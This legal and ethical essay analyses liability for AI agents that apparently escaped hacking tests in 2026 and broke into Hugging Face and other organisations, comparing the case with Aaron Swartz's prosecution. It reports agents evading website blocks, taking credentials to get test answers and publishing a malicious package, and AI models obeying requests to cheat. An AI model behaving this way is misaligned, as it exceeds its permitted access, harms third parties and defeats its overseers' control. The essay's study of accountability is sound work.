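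Proving knowledge is a bigger obstacle. LASST relies on section 1714.46 to stop OpenAI from blaming its agents, and argues that OpenAI is responsible as both the developer and the deployer. That may establish that the break-in was OpenAI's act, but not that OpenAI knew about it. By OpenAI's account, nobody there connected its agents with Hugging Face until a week after the break-in ended. The complaint cites a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that some agents described their conduct in their reasoning as "out of scope and unethical". This is evidence about the agents, and LASST would still have to show what a person at the company knew. Warnings from May and June could help if they made someone at OpenAI aware that agents were entering other companies' systems.

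LASST also has to show that it has standing to sue. Section 502 gives a civil claim to the owner of the computer or data, which in this case is Hugging Face. LASST sued under the Unfair Competition Law, which lets a claimant challenge business practices that violate another law if the claimant has lost money or property as a result. LASST says its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to brief regulators and the public about the incident. This argument has some support in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where the state's Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can have standing if it spends staff time countering a practice that threatens its existing mission. OpenAI could reply that LASST chose to give the briefings. Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, said the group sued because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was doing nothing.

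LASST is asking for a court order rather than damages. The order would forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without authorisation, or causing such access, including through its agents. If OpenAI is right that nobody knew about the July break-in at the time, such an order might not have covered it. An order requiring OpenAI to have a person watch every hacking test, or to physically disconnect the test machines from the internet, would be more useful. OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in "a serious incident" but said the lawsuit was "completely without merit".

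California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the same two defendants in the same court on 16 November, and his suit depends less on what anyone knew. He does not have to show that his office lost money. He also does not have to rely on the hacking statute, because the Unfair Competition Law separately forbids unfair and deceptive practices. California's Supreme Court has described liability under this law as strict. Bonta can therefore argue that it was unfair to test dangerous models in a poorly contained environment, and deceptive to assure the public about safeguards that did not work, without proving that OpenAI meant to hack or deceive anyone.

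Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the complaint blames a culture that put "growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "knowingly" developed its models without adequate safeguards. It is much easier to support an allegation that OpenAI knew its safeguards were weak than one that it knew about the break-in.

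Bonta's other claim is public nuisance, which covers conditions that interfere with the health, safety or comfort of a whole community. Polluted rivers are a traditional example. A break-in at one company does not fit easily, and Bonta seems to be relying on the risk of further escapes. He warns in the complaint that anything that relies on a computer or an internet connection could be at risk. What the defendant knew can still matter in a nuisance case. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld nuisance liability against paint companies, relying on evidence that they had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing of the hazard.

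According to Smalley, the state wants a court order against the practices, repayment of money that people and organisations lost, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total penalty depends on what counts as a violation. If a court counted each of the roughly 80 times that OpenAI allegedly lost control of its agents, each defendant would owe about $200,000. That amount is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size, and the court order would matter much more.

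OpenAI responds partly that it has already done what a responsible company should. A spokesperson pointed to its technical report, the independent report it had commissioned, its notices to affected organisations and its stronger safeguards, and complained that the state had singled OpenAI out. These measures may persuade a judge that a broad court order is unnecessary, but they are not a defence to what happened in July. Both suits are at an early stage, and the court has not decided whether OpenAI is liable in either.

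### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. The bill would amend the CFAA to make both operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking.

Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, describes the test for operators as knowingly running an AI agent that recklessly causes damage or loss through hacking. The position of "recklessly" matters, as it does in the present Act. Software cannot be reckless in the legal sense, so the word must describe a person. It most likely means that the operator knows it is running an agent and consciously takes an unjustified risk that the agent will do harm. 葉 (2026), in the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, describes a stricter test, under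 which the operator must know that its agent will recklessly cause harm. Very few operators know that in advance, so this test would achieve little.

Hawley's description supports the broader version. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that his bill would make users liable for reckless deployment and AI firms liable for reckless design. Under that version, prosecutors would no longer have to prove that an operator intended the access, the requirement that protects a laboratory after its fifth escape.

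The test for developers seems easier to meet. Mills says a developer would be liable if it knew, or had reason to know, what its system could do and failed to implement reasonable safeguards. 葉 agrees on this. Although Hawley talks of recklessness, this is a negligence standard. A developer could be guilty even if it never thought about the danger, as long as it should have. Few federal crimes require only negligence, and Murphy has said that executives could go to prison.

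OpenAI and Anthropic would both find it hard to deny knowing what their models could do, since they were testing how well the models could hack. A case against either would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. OpenAI would have to defend the restart on 7 July, and Anthropic would have to explain why nobody checked that its test machines were offline. Anthropic might succeed, because it had hired a specialist firm to provide the environment, but under a negligence standard an honest mistake is an excuse only if a careful company could also have made it.

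The developer's test could have its broadest effect on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. 葉 notes that users can remove such a model's safety restrictions. The developer will have reason to know this and cannot restore the restrictions after release. Courts would have to decide whether a safeguard that users can remove is reasonable. If it is not, publishing a capable open model could itself become a crime.

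The two senators would also let the US attorney general and state attorneys general bring cases, so a state could pursue a company even if the Justice Department chose not to. Their proposal could not support criminal charges over the July break-ins, because the Constitution forbids Congress to criminalize an act after it has happened.

The senators' bill has not become law. Graham (2026) wrote in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* on 1 October that they had introduced it, but LaCasse reported in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* the next day only that they planned to. Several Republicans at Hawley's hearing were more worried about falling behind China than about liability.

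### The same gap in Britain

The United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act 1990 produces much the same result as the CFAA, but it settles one point that the American statute leaves unclear. Under section 1, a person commits an offence by making a computer perform a function with intent to gain access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person *knows* that it is. An honest belief in permission therefore defeats the charge. This would protect Anthropic's staff and the reader with a mistaken email from a publisher. Swartz would have had a good defence for his first night of downloading, but a weaker one after he disguised his laptop.

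Section 1 also provides that the intent need not be directed at any particular computer. This would help prosecutors against someone like Morris, whose worm entered whatever machines it could find, but not against a laboratory that meant its agents to attack only its own machines, because the laboratory did not intend any access it knew to be unauthorised.

British law punishes recklessness in section 3, which covers unauthorised acts that the defendant knows might impair a computer. But the defendant must also know that the act is unauthorised. As in the CFAA, recklessness about the damage supports a conviction only if the prosecution also proves a guilty mind about the intrusion.

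The London law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), identifies the gap and asks whether Britain should make it an offence to release a dangerous system negligently or recklessly. Such an offence would have an advantage over the American bill because it would punish the decision to release the agent, which a person made, so prosecutors would not have to present the break-in as the operator's own act. The firm also warns that people who enter a system to defend it may have to rely on prosecutors' goodwill. Swartz's supporters made the same complaint about the CFAA, and any new offence that covers more people would make the problem worse.

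### Whether the cure would catch the next Swartz

Swartz's defenders complained that the CFAA covered too much, but Johnson titles his discussion of the 2026 incidents "For once, the CFAA is too narrow". If a legislature removed the intent requirement to hold OpenAI liable, it could also remove it for everyone else.

In a hypothetical case, a graduate student asks an AI agent to collect every article about a rare disease and then goes to bed. The library's website blocks the agent after a few hundred downloads. The agent switches to a new address, as OpenAI's agents did when websites refused them, and by morning it has copied 50,000 articles and slowed the site badly. The student has done far less than Swartz, who wrote the script, evaded the blocks himself and hid the laptop. The table compares the student with the two companies under the rules above.

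| Rule | OpenAI, Hugging Face break-in | Anthropic, three incidents | The student |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFAA today, obtaining information | Unlikely: no intended access | Unlikely: no intended access | Unlikely, unless the student wanted the agent to evade blocks |
| AI Agent Accountability Act, as operator | Probable, if the restart was reckless | Unlikely | Possible, if the student knew that agents evade blocks |
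| AI Agent Accountability Act, as developer | Probable, if its safeguards were unreasonable | Possible, if it should have checked the connection | Not liable; the agent's developer might be |
| Strict liability in criminal law, for all operators | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Strict liability in civil law, for developers only | Must pay | Must pay | Not liable; the agent's developer must pay |

Strict criminal liability for operators is the worst of these. It would make the student a criminal for something they neither wanted nor expected, and would treat Anthropic's mistake like a deliberate attack.

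The operator's test in the Hawley–Murphy bill requires recklessness, which may offer less protection than it appears to. Recklessness depends on knowing about a risk, and after the publicity of 2026 many people who use AI agents know that the agents sometimes get round blocks. A prosecutor could argue that anyone who has read the news and still leaves an agent running overnight has consciously taken that risk. The defence would argue that the risk is small and the research worthwhile. A jury might well agree, but prosecutors could use the threat of a felony trial to obtain a guilty plea, as they tried to with Swartz.

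Confining the new liability to civil claims would remove that threat. Ohm suggested one version to the Senate. LaCasse reports that Ohm would amend the CFAA to let victims sue developers and deployers when an AI agent commits a cyberattack, and would reserve strict liability for serious injuries and deaths. Swartz's case shows that civil liability can be much milder. JSTOR settled with him in June 2011, after he handed over his copies of the articles. If only civil law had applied, the matter would have ended there, a month before the federal indictment.

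Civil liability can still ruin an individual. A hacked company's losses include the cost of finding out what happened, and a forensic investigation can easily cost more than a student earns in a year. If strict liability applied to every operator, the student would owe all of it. Ohm's limit would protect the student, since a slow library website injures nobody, but it would also require Hugging Face to prove fault.

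The alternative is to confine strict liability to developers, who can test an agent before releasing it, buy insurance, and spread the cost over millions of customers. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would move in this direction by making it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The rule would have to define "developer" to cover only companies that train powerful models or sell agents built on them. In its ordinary sense, the word also covers Swartz, who wrote his own script, and a student who connects a commercial model to a home-made download tool.

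Limiting liability to developers would not be enough if the liability were still criminal. Under the Hawley–Murphy test for developers, an engineer could go to prison for failing to take a precaution that nobody had thought of. That rule is harsher than any Swartz faced, because every charge against him required proof of some intent.

Making strict liability civil and limiting it to commercial developers would almost completely answer the objection from Swartz's case. But a rich company might simply pay the damages. Repairs probably cost Hugging Face far less than a delay in testing would have cost OpenAI, which is why Weil wants damages to reflect how much worse an accident could have been. A legislature that also wanted a criminal penalty could apply it to companies that keep running agents after repeated escapes, and require proof that the people in charge knew of the risk.

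## Moral responsibility when the software chose the means

Blaming someone means judging that they did wrong, whereas a legislature can make a company pay for a break-in without making that judgment. People also blame each other for things that are not crimes, so even if a prosecutor struggles to prove intent, that does not settle whether OpenAI or Anthropic deserves blame. But it is unclear whether anyone can deserve blame for a step that software chose on its own.

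### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) makes the best-known argument that sometimes nobody can be held responsible for what a machine does. Matthias starts from the ordinary rule that the operator is responsible as long as the machine works as the manufacturer specified, and otherwise the manufacturer is. This rule assigns responsibility to whoever had control. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle normally is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is.

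Matthias thinks this rule fails for machines that go on learning after they leave the factory. In one of his examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings and that nobody could have predicted the delay. The argument has four steps:

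1. People deserve blame for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and could foresee it.
2. The people who build and run a learning machine lack that control and foresight over some of what it does.
3. The machine itself cannot deserve blame.
4. For some of what the machine does, therefore, nobody deserves blame.

Matthias leaves the third step largely unstated. Swartz was what Matthias calls a "coder", someone who writes a program line by line and controls everything it does, so the argument does not apply to him. As programs learn more for themselves, Matthias writes, the coder becomes a "creator of software organisms".

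*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) applies the argument to AI agents. A user may set a lawful goal, and the agent may still commit a crime because of an error, faulty training or instructions that an outsider has planted in something it reads. The agent also follows the developer's standing instructions as well as the user's, which makes it harder to trace a bad decision to one person. Of the 2026 incidents, the Medicare breach fits best, since the agent's task was only to research medical spending.

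### Objections to each step

*Find the Gap* disputes the first step. Gaps in knowledge and control are common in human life, and people still hold each other responsible. A driver who falls asleep has no control during the crash but may deserve blame for setting out tired. This is a good objection if "control" means control over every detail. But it still seems unfair to blame someone who could not have known that anything might go wrong.

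The sleeping driver also shows a weakness in the second step, because he did have control when he set out. Similarly, the operator of an AI agent chooses its task, its tools, its internet access and how closely anyone watches it, though not the steps it takes. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, which says the lift's maker might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings, but he calls this "a different point". It is central for an AI laboratory, because the most serious complaint against OpenAI concerns a decision made by people, to restart its tests on 7 July.

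In another footnote, Matthias accepts that a maker can predict a machine's behaviour statistically, but says that this does not help with responsibility because it does not guarantee against errors. That conclusion seems hasty. A laboratory that knows roughly how often its agents escape can decide whether the work is worth the risk, even if it cannot tell who the next victim will be, and other people can blame it for deciding badly.

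In a thesis on unforeseen harms from autonomous systems, Porter traces responsibility to the people who decided to delegate. An advantage of this view is that operators answer for something they did. It is sensible to give a well-tested agent a literature search, but not all of a company's passwords over a holiday weekend. But if the decision to delegate was reasonable, we can use Porter's view to identify who is responsible without being able to show that they deserve any blame.

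A few writers reject the third step. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* describes Christian List's suggestion that some AI systems resemble organised groups, and that people could hold them responsible in a similar way. But *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* points out that holding someone responsible makes little sense unless they can understand the complaint and respond to it appropriately. A company's directors can do that on its behalf. An AI model can write an apology, but unless the developer retrains it, its next run normally starts from the same model, so the developer has to make the response that matters.

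In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. According to *Tragic Choices*, he argues that if responsibility for what a machine did can be traced to human beings, they are responsible and there is no gap. If it cannot, and the machine is not a suitable target for blame either, then there is nobody people ought to blame, so nothing is missing. One of Matthias's own examples gives this some support. A NASA technician steering a vehicle on Mars by radio, with signals that take twenty minutes to arrive, loses it down a hole in a sandstorm. Matthias says nobody is responsible and society simply bears the cost.

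Tigard is right that some harms are nobody's fault. His argument is less reassuring about AI agents than about sandstorms, because people decide in advance how much control anyone will have over an agent. A company can arrange its work so that no one reads the alerts, and then truthfully report that no one knew. *Find the Gap* also criticizes Tigard for not explaining what justifies holding people responsible. It argues that the practice is justified because it helps people become more responsible. On that view, blaming a laboratory for poor containment serves a purpose if its staff then take more care.

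*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) calls people "fatalists" if they think nothing can close the gap and "deflationists" if they think existing institutions can cope with it. The laboratory break-ins mostly favour the deflationists, because people at the laboratories set up the tests and could have set them up differently. The fatalists have a better case when an ordinary user gives a harmless task to a product that has always behaved well, although even then the developer may have known more than the user.

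### Whether the software meant to do it

If nobody at OpenAI intended to enter Hugging Face's servers, perhaps the models did. In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), Hal Ashton tries to define precisely what it would mean for an algorithm to have intent. Ashton takes the definitions from criminal law and assumes that something can have intent without a human brain.

Under Ashton's definition, a program directly intends a result if four things are true when it acts. It could have done something else, it can observe or infer the result, it predicts that its action can cause the result, and it either aims at the result or passes over an alternative it predicts is less likely to cause it. It also directly intends any step necessary for a result it intends. It "obliquely" intends a side effect if it predicts that the effect is almost certain to follow, either from the action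 or from the plan's success.

Suppose an AI agent has to obtain a report from a rival firm's private server. It could email the firm and ask, which would probably fail, or log in with a leaked password. It logs in, although it predicts that doing so will lock out the employee who owns the password and has a one-in-fifty chance of crashing the server.

| Result | The agent's prediction | Status on Ashton's definitions |
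|---|---|---|
| Obtaining the report | Likely | Directly intended, as the aim |
| Entering the server | Necessary for the plan | Directly intended, as a means |
| Locking out the employee | Certain if the login works | Obliquely intended, as a side effect |
| Crashing the server | One chance in fifty | Directly intended, because an email would have been safer |

The last row shows that the definition is too broad. Ashton defends the condition about safer alternatives with the example of someone who fires a loaded gun at another person's head and then denies aiming to harm them. The condition works when harm is very likely, but when the risk is only 2 per cent, it treats recklessness as intent. The other three rows seem right, and they would not change if the password did not work, because Ashton judges intent at the moment of acting.

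Above the Law's *OpenAI’s New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* reaches a similar conclusion about the Hugging Face break-in without a formal definition. Joe Patrice writes that the models were "certainly seeking to access Hugging Face's system on purpose". This is correct under Ashton's definition, since the agents entered the servers to get the test answers. Anthropic's Mythos 5 is a harder case. Ashton judges intent by the program's beliefs about the world, and that model had concluded that everything around it was simulated. It intended to publish a malicious package, but arguably not to infect anyone's real computer.

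Descriptions like these are useful because engineers who know that an agent was looking for test answers, not money, can guess where it will go next. But describing an agent's aims doesn't mean blaming it. Ashton mentions that New Caledonian crows can make hooks out of wire, which suggests that they too can act with intent. If a crow used its hook to take someone's lunch, it would have meant to get the food, but most people wouldn't think it had done something morally wrong.

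The agent's aim does not automatically belong to its operator either. Ashton thinks an algorithm's intent might be useful evidence of its owner's state of mind but would not prove it. Patrice also separates the two in Above the Law. After finding a purpose in the models, Patrice asks who intended to hack and answers that OpenAI had shown an intent to keep its models contained.

### Punishing the software

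Abbott and Sarch consider punishing the AI system itself. The case for this is strongest when no person has done anything seriously wrong. In one of their examples, two expert programmers separately write code for a self-driving car, and their code interacts in a way neither could reasonably have foreseen, causing the car to deliberately hit people wearing striped shirts. If a court condemned the system, the victims might feel that the law had taken their side. Punishment might also deter people, though not other machines. If a court could order the system destroyed, owners would have a reason to prevent such harm because they could lose a valuable product.

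Abbott and Sarch answer the objection that a machine has no guilty mind by noting that companies don't literally have one either, and that courts attribute employees' states of mind to companies. They admit that this is harder with software, because in the cases they care about there may be no guilty person whose state of mind a court could attribute to it. They argue only that the law's notion of culpability can differ from the moral one, not that AI is morally responsible.

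They also list several drawbacks of punishing an AI system. It could harm innocent people who own or use the system, and could amount to satisfying a public demand for revenge. It might also suggest that AI is an actor on a par with a human being, which could encourage people to claim rights for it. These drawbacks seem hard to justify when the punishment can deter only by influencing people. A court that wants OpenAI to contain its agents better can fine OpenAI, and a fine might deter the company more than losing a research model it never planned to release.

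### What people ask machines to do

Someone who wants a wrong done may find it convenient to let a machine choose how. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in 13 experiments, reported in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. In the first, 597 people saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported, so reporting a six paid six cents whatever the die had shown. One group reported the rolls themselves. The others used one of three methods to instruct a machine to report for them.

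| Method | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | Reported each roll | 95% |
| Explicit rules | Told the machine what to report for each of the six numbers | About 75% |
| Training data | Chose one of three sets of examples, from honest to fully dishonest | About 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second experiment with 801 people, participants who were offered a machine could choose whether to use it. About half did, and their results were much the same.

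The difference between the second and fourth rows matters most here. To cheat with explicit rules, participants had to write down that a two should become a six, while with the dial they only had to ask for profit. Köbis and colleagues think that people avoid cheating partly because they do not want to look dishonest to themselves or others. A vague goal lets them benefit from a lie without spelling it out, and still say they never asked for one.

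The 15 per cent figure warrants some caution because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest. People who chose at random would have been "honest" about 14 per cent of the time, and some participants may have picked a middle setting without much thought. The researchers got the same main results when they measured how far the reports exceeded the real rolls, but careless choices would have raised that measure too. The evidence is stronger for the direction of the effect than for its exact size.

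The effect also depends on how people give their instructions. When 390 participants wrote to their agents in ordinary language, only about a quarter of the instructions asked for cheating, by the participants' own account, and there was no clear sign that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans. Across the die game and a second game about declaring income for tax, human agents obeyed roughly 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat fully, while AI models obeyed about 95 per cent in the die game and 60 per cent in the tax game. The researchers used older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the rates may not hold for the agents of 2026.

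Delegation does not always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports more prosocial behavior when people delegated in a game where group members must contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. Delegating to other people can also lead to worse behavior. The same paper describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people who let someone else decide how much to give away tended to choose whoever would give least.

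These results are a good reason not to accept "I only gave it a goal" as a complete excuse. The sales manager who told an agent to get a rival's customer list "by any means" may have hoped for a break-in and preferred not to say so. But the experiments provide little evidence about operators who wanted nothing wrong done. In the die game, false reports were the only way to increase profit, so the goal itself called for lying, whereas a request for statistics on medical spending does not call for a break-in. And when participants asked for honesty, their agents nearly always complied, but the problem in 2026 was that agents did things their operators had not wanted.

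One way to tell the two kinds of operator apart is to ask whether they would have approved the agent's plan if they had seen it first. Most participants who chose "maximize profit" presumably would have, while OpenAI would almost certainly have refused permission to attack Hugging Face. Nobody can observe this directly, but how operators respond when they learn what the agent did is good evidence of it. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests and told the organisations affected. An operator who discovers a break-in and quietly keeps the stolen files has accepted what the agent did, however vague the original instruction was.

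### The same risk with different luck

In a hypothetical case, two laboratories have each seen an AI agent escape from a sealed test. Both make the same repair and restart the next day, knowing the repair may not hold. Both agents escape again and try a leaked password for a hospital supplier. The first agent fails because the password's owner changed it an hour earlier. The second gets in, and the supplier loses a week's orders.

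Most people would be angrier with the second laboratory, although both made the same decision with the same knowledge. Philosophers call this moral luck, because blame seems to depend on something outside a person's control. Anthropic's tests are close to a real example. The people who started the six runs that ended in break-ins had no reason to think they were doing anything different from the people who started the others.

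If people deserve blame for their choices, the two laboratories deserve equal blame. Outsiders seldom know how big a risk someone took, so part of the extra anger at the second laboratory may come from a reasonable inference that serious harm resulted from a big risk. That inference no longer justifies the extra anger once they know that the risks were equal. Blaming only the laboratory that caused the harm would also give the other little reason to change.

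But the laboratory whose agent did the damage does seem to be in a different position. Kiener gives a plausible explanation in *AI and Responsibility*, using Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver does not deserve blame, but it would be callous of him to call the death bad luck and say it had nothing to do with him. Kiener argues that people are answerable whenever they cause a kind of harm they had a duty to guard against, even if they took every care. The driver owes the child's parents an explanation and an acknowledgement of his part in the death, and perhaps an apology.

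Kiener notes that another philosopher, Shoemaker, disagrees. Shoemaker thinks people are answerable only for things that reflect their judgement, and the accident does not reflect the driver's. But the driver's duty to face the parents is hard to explain if he has nothing to answer for. On Kiener's view, the two laboratories are equally to blame for restarting, and the second must also answer to the supplier.

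Kiener concludes that AI leaves too many people responsible rather than too few. Engineers, testers, compliance officers and users might all have contributed to an accident with a self-driving vehicle. At OpenAI, those responsible could similarly include everyone who saw one of the early warnings and whoever approved the restart. All of them may have something to explain, but they don't all deserve the same blame, and each can blame the others. A general apology from the company would not show who took an unreasonable risk.

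### A method chosen and a method forbidden

Swartz chose the method himself, so there is no responsibility gap over the downloading. People can agree on that and still disagree about whether he deserves blame. Someone who thinks academic articles should be free can hold him fully responsible and admire him for what he did, while someone who thinks he abused MIT's hospitality will blame him.

Swartz probably did not want the servers to fail. On Kiener's view, he would still owe JSTOR an answer for the failures, because anyone who sends a service that many requests has some duty not to overload it. He might also deserve some blame for the October failures, because JSTOR had already blocked him by then.

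If a company explicitly tells its AI agent to stay out of other people's systems and the agent breaks into one, the company deserves less blame than a deliberate intruder, because it neither chose nor accepted the method. The ban excuses the company only to the extent that it had reason to expect the ban to work. Köbis and colleagues found that a general reminder about honesty and fairness did little to stop three of the four AI models from cheating in the die game. The most effective method was an explicit ban on misreporting the rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions, and even that did not always work. A company that has seen its agents ignore such bans needs other precautions. Its excuse is even weaker if it knows that its own training of the agents rewarded cheating.

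The instructions for Anthropic's hacking tests did not forbid attacks on real organisations, but staff thought the machines were offline. That belief is as good evidence as a ban would have been that they did not want a break-in. Still, adding a ban would have taken almost no effort, and leaving it out was a small fault. With a ban in its instructions, Opus 4.7 might have stopped once it recognised that its target was real.

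## Whether Swartz and the AI companies were held to different standards

Many people who compare Swartz with the AI companies care more about who gets the benefit of the doubt than about how blame should work. They accuse officials of reading intent more broadly when the suspect is one person with a laptop than when it is a valuable company.

The strongest version of the accusation is that prosecutors inferred Swartz's intent from a script, some false names and an old essay, taking the least charitable reading of each, while OpenAI and Anthropic have largely supplied the public account of their own intentions. On this view, people treat the companies' disclosures as a sign of responsibility and their tests as useful research, and the companies keep whatever they learned. Swartz may also have wanted the articles for research, but prosecutors still charged him.

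Pixel Envy's *Who Is Legally to Blame for Autonomous A.I. Hacks?*, a blog post, complains that plainly illegal acts "somehow become a grey area" when a highly valued AI company is responsible. Laurie Voss asks in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* what happened to law enforcement, and whether "everybody" is "just being nice about it". As an argument, the accusation has these parts:

1. What the companies' agents did was at least as bad as what Swartz did.
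2. It caused at least as much harm.
3. The same law applied.
4. Federal prosecutors charged Swartz and have not charged the companies.
5. The difference must therefore come from who they are.

The conclusion follows only if nothing else separates the cases, and the list leaves out what the people involved wanted and knew.

### Conduct and harm

If "conduct" means what happened on the computers, the agents' conduct was worse, because taking credentials and entering private servers is more plainly unauthorised than copying articles one may lawfully read. But prosecutors charge people, so they must look at what people did. Swartz chose JSTOR, and *Library licensing and criminal law* recounts that he allegedly restored the connection after JSTOR and MIT disabled the automated downloading. Nobody has shown that any employee of OpenAI or Anthropic chose the organisations whose servers the agents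 entered.

Alston & Bird write that a human who "knowingly" exploited an unknown flaw to enter another organisation's systems would have committed a crime. A human who did the same thing unknowingly would also have a defence, so this doesn't show that the law is softer on machines, though a critic might read it as an admission that it is.

OpenAI came closest to Swartz's persistence when it restarted its hacking tests after agents had taken over part of its network. Both continued after a warning, but Swartz went back for the articles that JSTOR was trying to protect, while OpenAI resumed attacks on its own test machines.

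The harm is closer to equal. Hugging Face had to rebuild the compromised machines, replace credentials and bring in outside forensic specialists. It found no tampering with its public models or datasets. According to the security software company Elastic, Hugging Face reported that the only customer content the agents accessed was solutions to hacking exercises in five datasets. Swartz's downloads disrupted JSTOR's service, but prosecutors never alleged that he had published any of the articles.

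Joe Patrice argues in Above the Law that if the Justice Department prosecutes people for downloading documents they are entitled to read, the Hugging Face break-in did "more than enough harm". He is right about the offence of obtaining information, but he still concludes that OpenAI's test lacked the hallmarks of criminal recklessness. The harm is a good reason to investigate, but it does not make up for the lack of intent.

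### The law and the charges so far

The statute is the same, but courts and prosecutors read it more narrowly than they did in 2011. *Van Buren* and the Justice Department's 2022 charging policy protect individuals as well as companies. Convicting a student who repeated Swartz's downloads would be harder today than it would have been then, so some of the difference in treatment may be due to when the cases arose.

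A fairer comparison would be between the companies and an individual in the same position in 2026. Suppose a hobbyist tests an AI model on hacking exercises at home, believes the test machine is offline, and learns from the news that the agent has broken into Hugging Face. The hobbyist has the same defence as Anthropic. But investigators would probably take every computer in the house before hearing that defence, and the hobbyist might spend a year's income on a lawyer. If so, the double standard would appear during the investigation, before anyone decided whether to bring charges.

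So far, prosecutors have charged only Swartz. Combs (2026) reported in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* that the FBI declined to comment in July. ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026), an Associated Press report from 24 September, adds that the bureau had not publicly announced any investigation. No federal charge over the break-ins had become public by early December.

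Other authorities have been more active:

- Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether its safety controls violated consumer protection law, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*.
- California issued a subpoena of its own before it sued. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, also mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission was stepping up a probe of OpenAI and other developers.
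- Delaware's justice department served a subpoena a year after approving OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit business, as Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, reported.
- Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September. Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, reports that he called decisions by OpenAI's leaders "reckless".

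No one has announced a criminal case over any of these, but federal charges may still come. Grand juries work in secret, and prosecutors generally have five years to bring federal charges. Swartz's federal indictment came more than six months after his arrest, and by early December, less than five months had passed since the Hugging Face break-in.

### Who holds the evidence

The accusation of a double standard is most persuasive when it concerns evidence. Federal officials looked for evidence of Swartz's intent, even questioning his friends and seeking old versions of the manifesto.

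Much of the evidence about OpenAI's state of mind is in the company's own records. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, told the Associated Press that accountability will depend on what the companies knew while developing their models, how well they understood what could happen, and what safeguards they had. An outsider would need internal messages, alerts and test instructions to establish any of that.

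Hugging Face, the victim of the break-in, had to ask OpenAI for records. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, wanted the agents' full "traces", which record what the engineers asked the agents to do and the steps the agents then took. He said in CBS News' *Transcript* (2026) that these help people tell a human mistake from a fault in the system. OpenAI had not agreed to hand them over by 27 July, according to Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* notes that California's new law on advanced AI did not require OpenAI to report the break-in.

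Besides OpenAI, two organisations that study AI risks, METR and Redwood Research, examined the incident, according to Lawfare. METR's report, going by its title as listed in CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework*, investigates the "agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration". That is valuable for understanding the break-in, but a prosecutor would be more interested in the staff's reasoning. Outside researchers also depend on the company for access, whereas a grand jury can demand emails.

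Legal experts told the Associated Press that a criminal case would face an extremely high burden, partly because there is no evidence that anyone designed the models to hack other networks. They may be right, but the lack of evidence would mean more if someone with the power to demand evidence had looked and found none. The published facts do suggest that OpenAI did not want this break-in, so critics have a stronger complaint about how little federal officials seem to have investigated than about how anyone has interpreted those facts.

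### What the victims wanted

JSTOR called Swartz's downloading a "significant misuse" of its service, but it settled with him and, according to Lawrence Lessig, asked the government to drop the case. Prosecutors went ahead anyway, which they were entitled to do because the government, not the victim, decides whether to pursue a criminal case.

MIT stayed neutral. Marty Weinberg, one of Swartz's lawyers, told *The Boston Globe* that he had nearly negotiated a plea deal with no prison time, and that JSTOR had agreed to it but MIT would not. If he was right, MIT had more influence than its own lawyers believed. His account is difficult to reconcile with other defence lawyers' recollection that prosecutors never guaranteed Swartz would stay out of prison, although Weinberg said only that a deal was close.

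Hugging Face went to law enforcement before it knew whose agents had broken in. Delangue told CBS that the company had to report the attack. When the interviewer asked whether it was a crime, he did not answer directly, but called it "very weird and unprecedented." He later said that engineers sometimes make mistakes, and compared the agents to a dishwasher that people leave running unattended until it leaks. He also said that cyberattacks must "stay illegal" and that companies should be accountable for their agents.

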